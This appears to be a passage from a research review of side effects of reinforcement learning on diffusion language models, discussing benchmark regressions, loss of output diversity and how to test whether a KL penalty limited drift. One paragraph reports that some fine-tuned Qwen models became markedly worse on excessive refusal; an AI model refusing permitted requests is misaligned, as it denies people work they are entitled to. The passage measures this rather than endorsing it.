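The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes several side effects of combining reinforcement learning with training for fewer steps. The network's predictions became more confident, and the team says the shorter responses lose some of the benefit of longer reasoning. The model also specialised in writing with few steps, so its accuracy gained little beyond 48 steps, whereas the earlier checkpoint kept improving up to 192. The finished model still occasionally gets stuck repeating a word. Because both kinds of training happened together, the results don't show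 which one caused each change.

The report's main benchmarks cover capability and speed, not safety or the variety of responses. The report compares the finished model with the autoregressive Gemma 4 it came from. The finished model scored 77.6% on MMLU-Pro, against 82.6% for Gemma 4, and 97.4% on the instruction-following test IFEval, against 98.7%. These differences include the effect of converting the model to diffusion, so they can't be used to estimate the loss in performance from reinforcement learning alone.

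Other published drops in score come from training that failed to improve the skill it targeted, so they don't show how much a successful run weakens other skills. In Ou and colleagues' comparison, training LLaDA-8B on code with the wd1 method lowered its average score on MBPP+, a programming test, from 37.1% to 33.4%. Yang and colleagues found a larger drop on mathematics when they trained Dream-7B with SPG, from 77.2% to 59.4% on GSM8K and from 39.6% to 25.2% on MATH.

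#### Results from autoregressive models

Studies of autoregressive models offer useful test designs, though their results may not apply to models whose likelihoods are only bounded. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests models before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. One model's IFEval score fell from 66.2% to 59.6% and another's only from 69.3% to 68.1%, so the same training can have quite different side effects on different models.

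The effect of reinforcement learning on diversity also depends on the starting point. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows several lines of models through their training stages and measures how much their responses differ in meaning. In one line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. In another line, where diversity was already very low, reinforcement learning increased it on most tasks.

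A small KL divergence doesn't rule out a loss of diversity. If the reference model uses ten methods equally often and the trained model always uses one of them, the divergence between their choices of method is only 2.3 nats. A test for lost diversity needs many responses to each prompt, and for diffusion models it also needs a fixed sampler. Ni and colleagues gave LLaDA 1,024 attempts at each problem in a programming test, using the same weights but different filling orders. The model solved 21.3% of the problems only when it wrote from left to right, and 0.6% only when it chose its own order.

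Averaging scores across different kinds of test can hide a regression. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares public fine-tuned models with their originals on safety, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general capability. General capability fell by an average of 9.5 points among Llama models and 9.2 among Qwen models, but on excessive refusal the Llama models improved by about 2.6 points while the Qwen models got worse by 20.1. *CapTrack* (2026) finds that most earlier studies of forgetting cover only a small part of what users rely on, and that changes in how models behave and interact have been studied much less than lost knowledge.

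#### Whether the penalty was responsible

Evidence that a model stayed near its reference doesn't show that the KL penalty kept it there. Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. They found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, with the same or better performance on the target task. They attribute this to training on the model's own responses, not to the KL penalty.

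To show that the penalty worked, the developer needs a second run with β = 0 and everything else unchanged. The two runs should be compared at checkpoints where they earn the same reward, because a penalty that merely slows learning also reduces drift. The comparison also needs several random seeds, because diffusion models' results can vary widely between runs. If the run without the penalty has the same counts and the same scores on benchmarks outside the training tasks, the comparison provides no evidence that the penalty limited drift.
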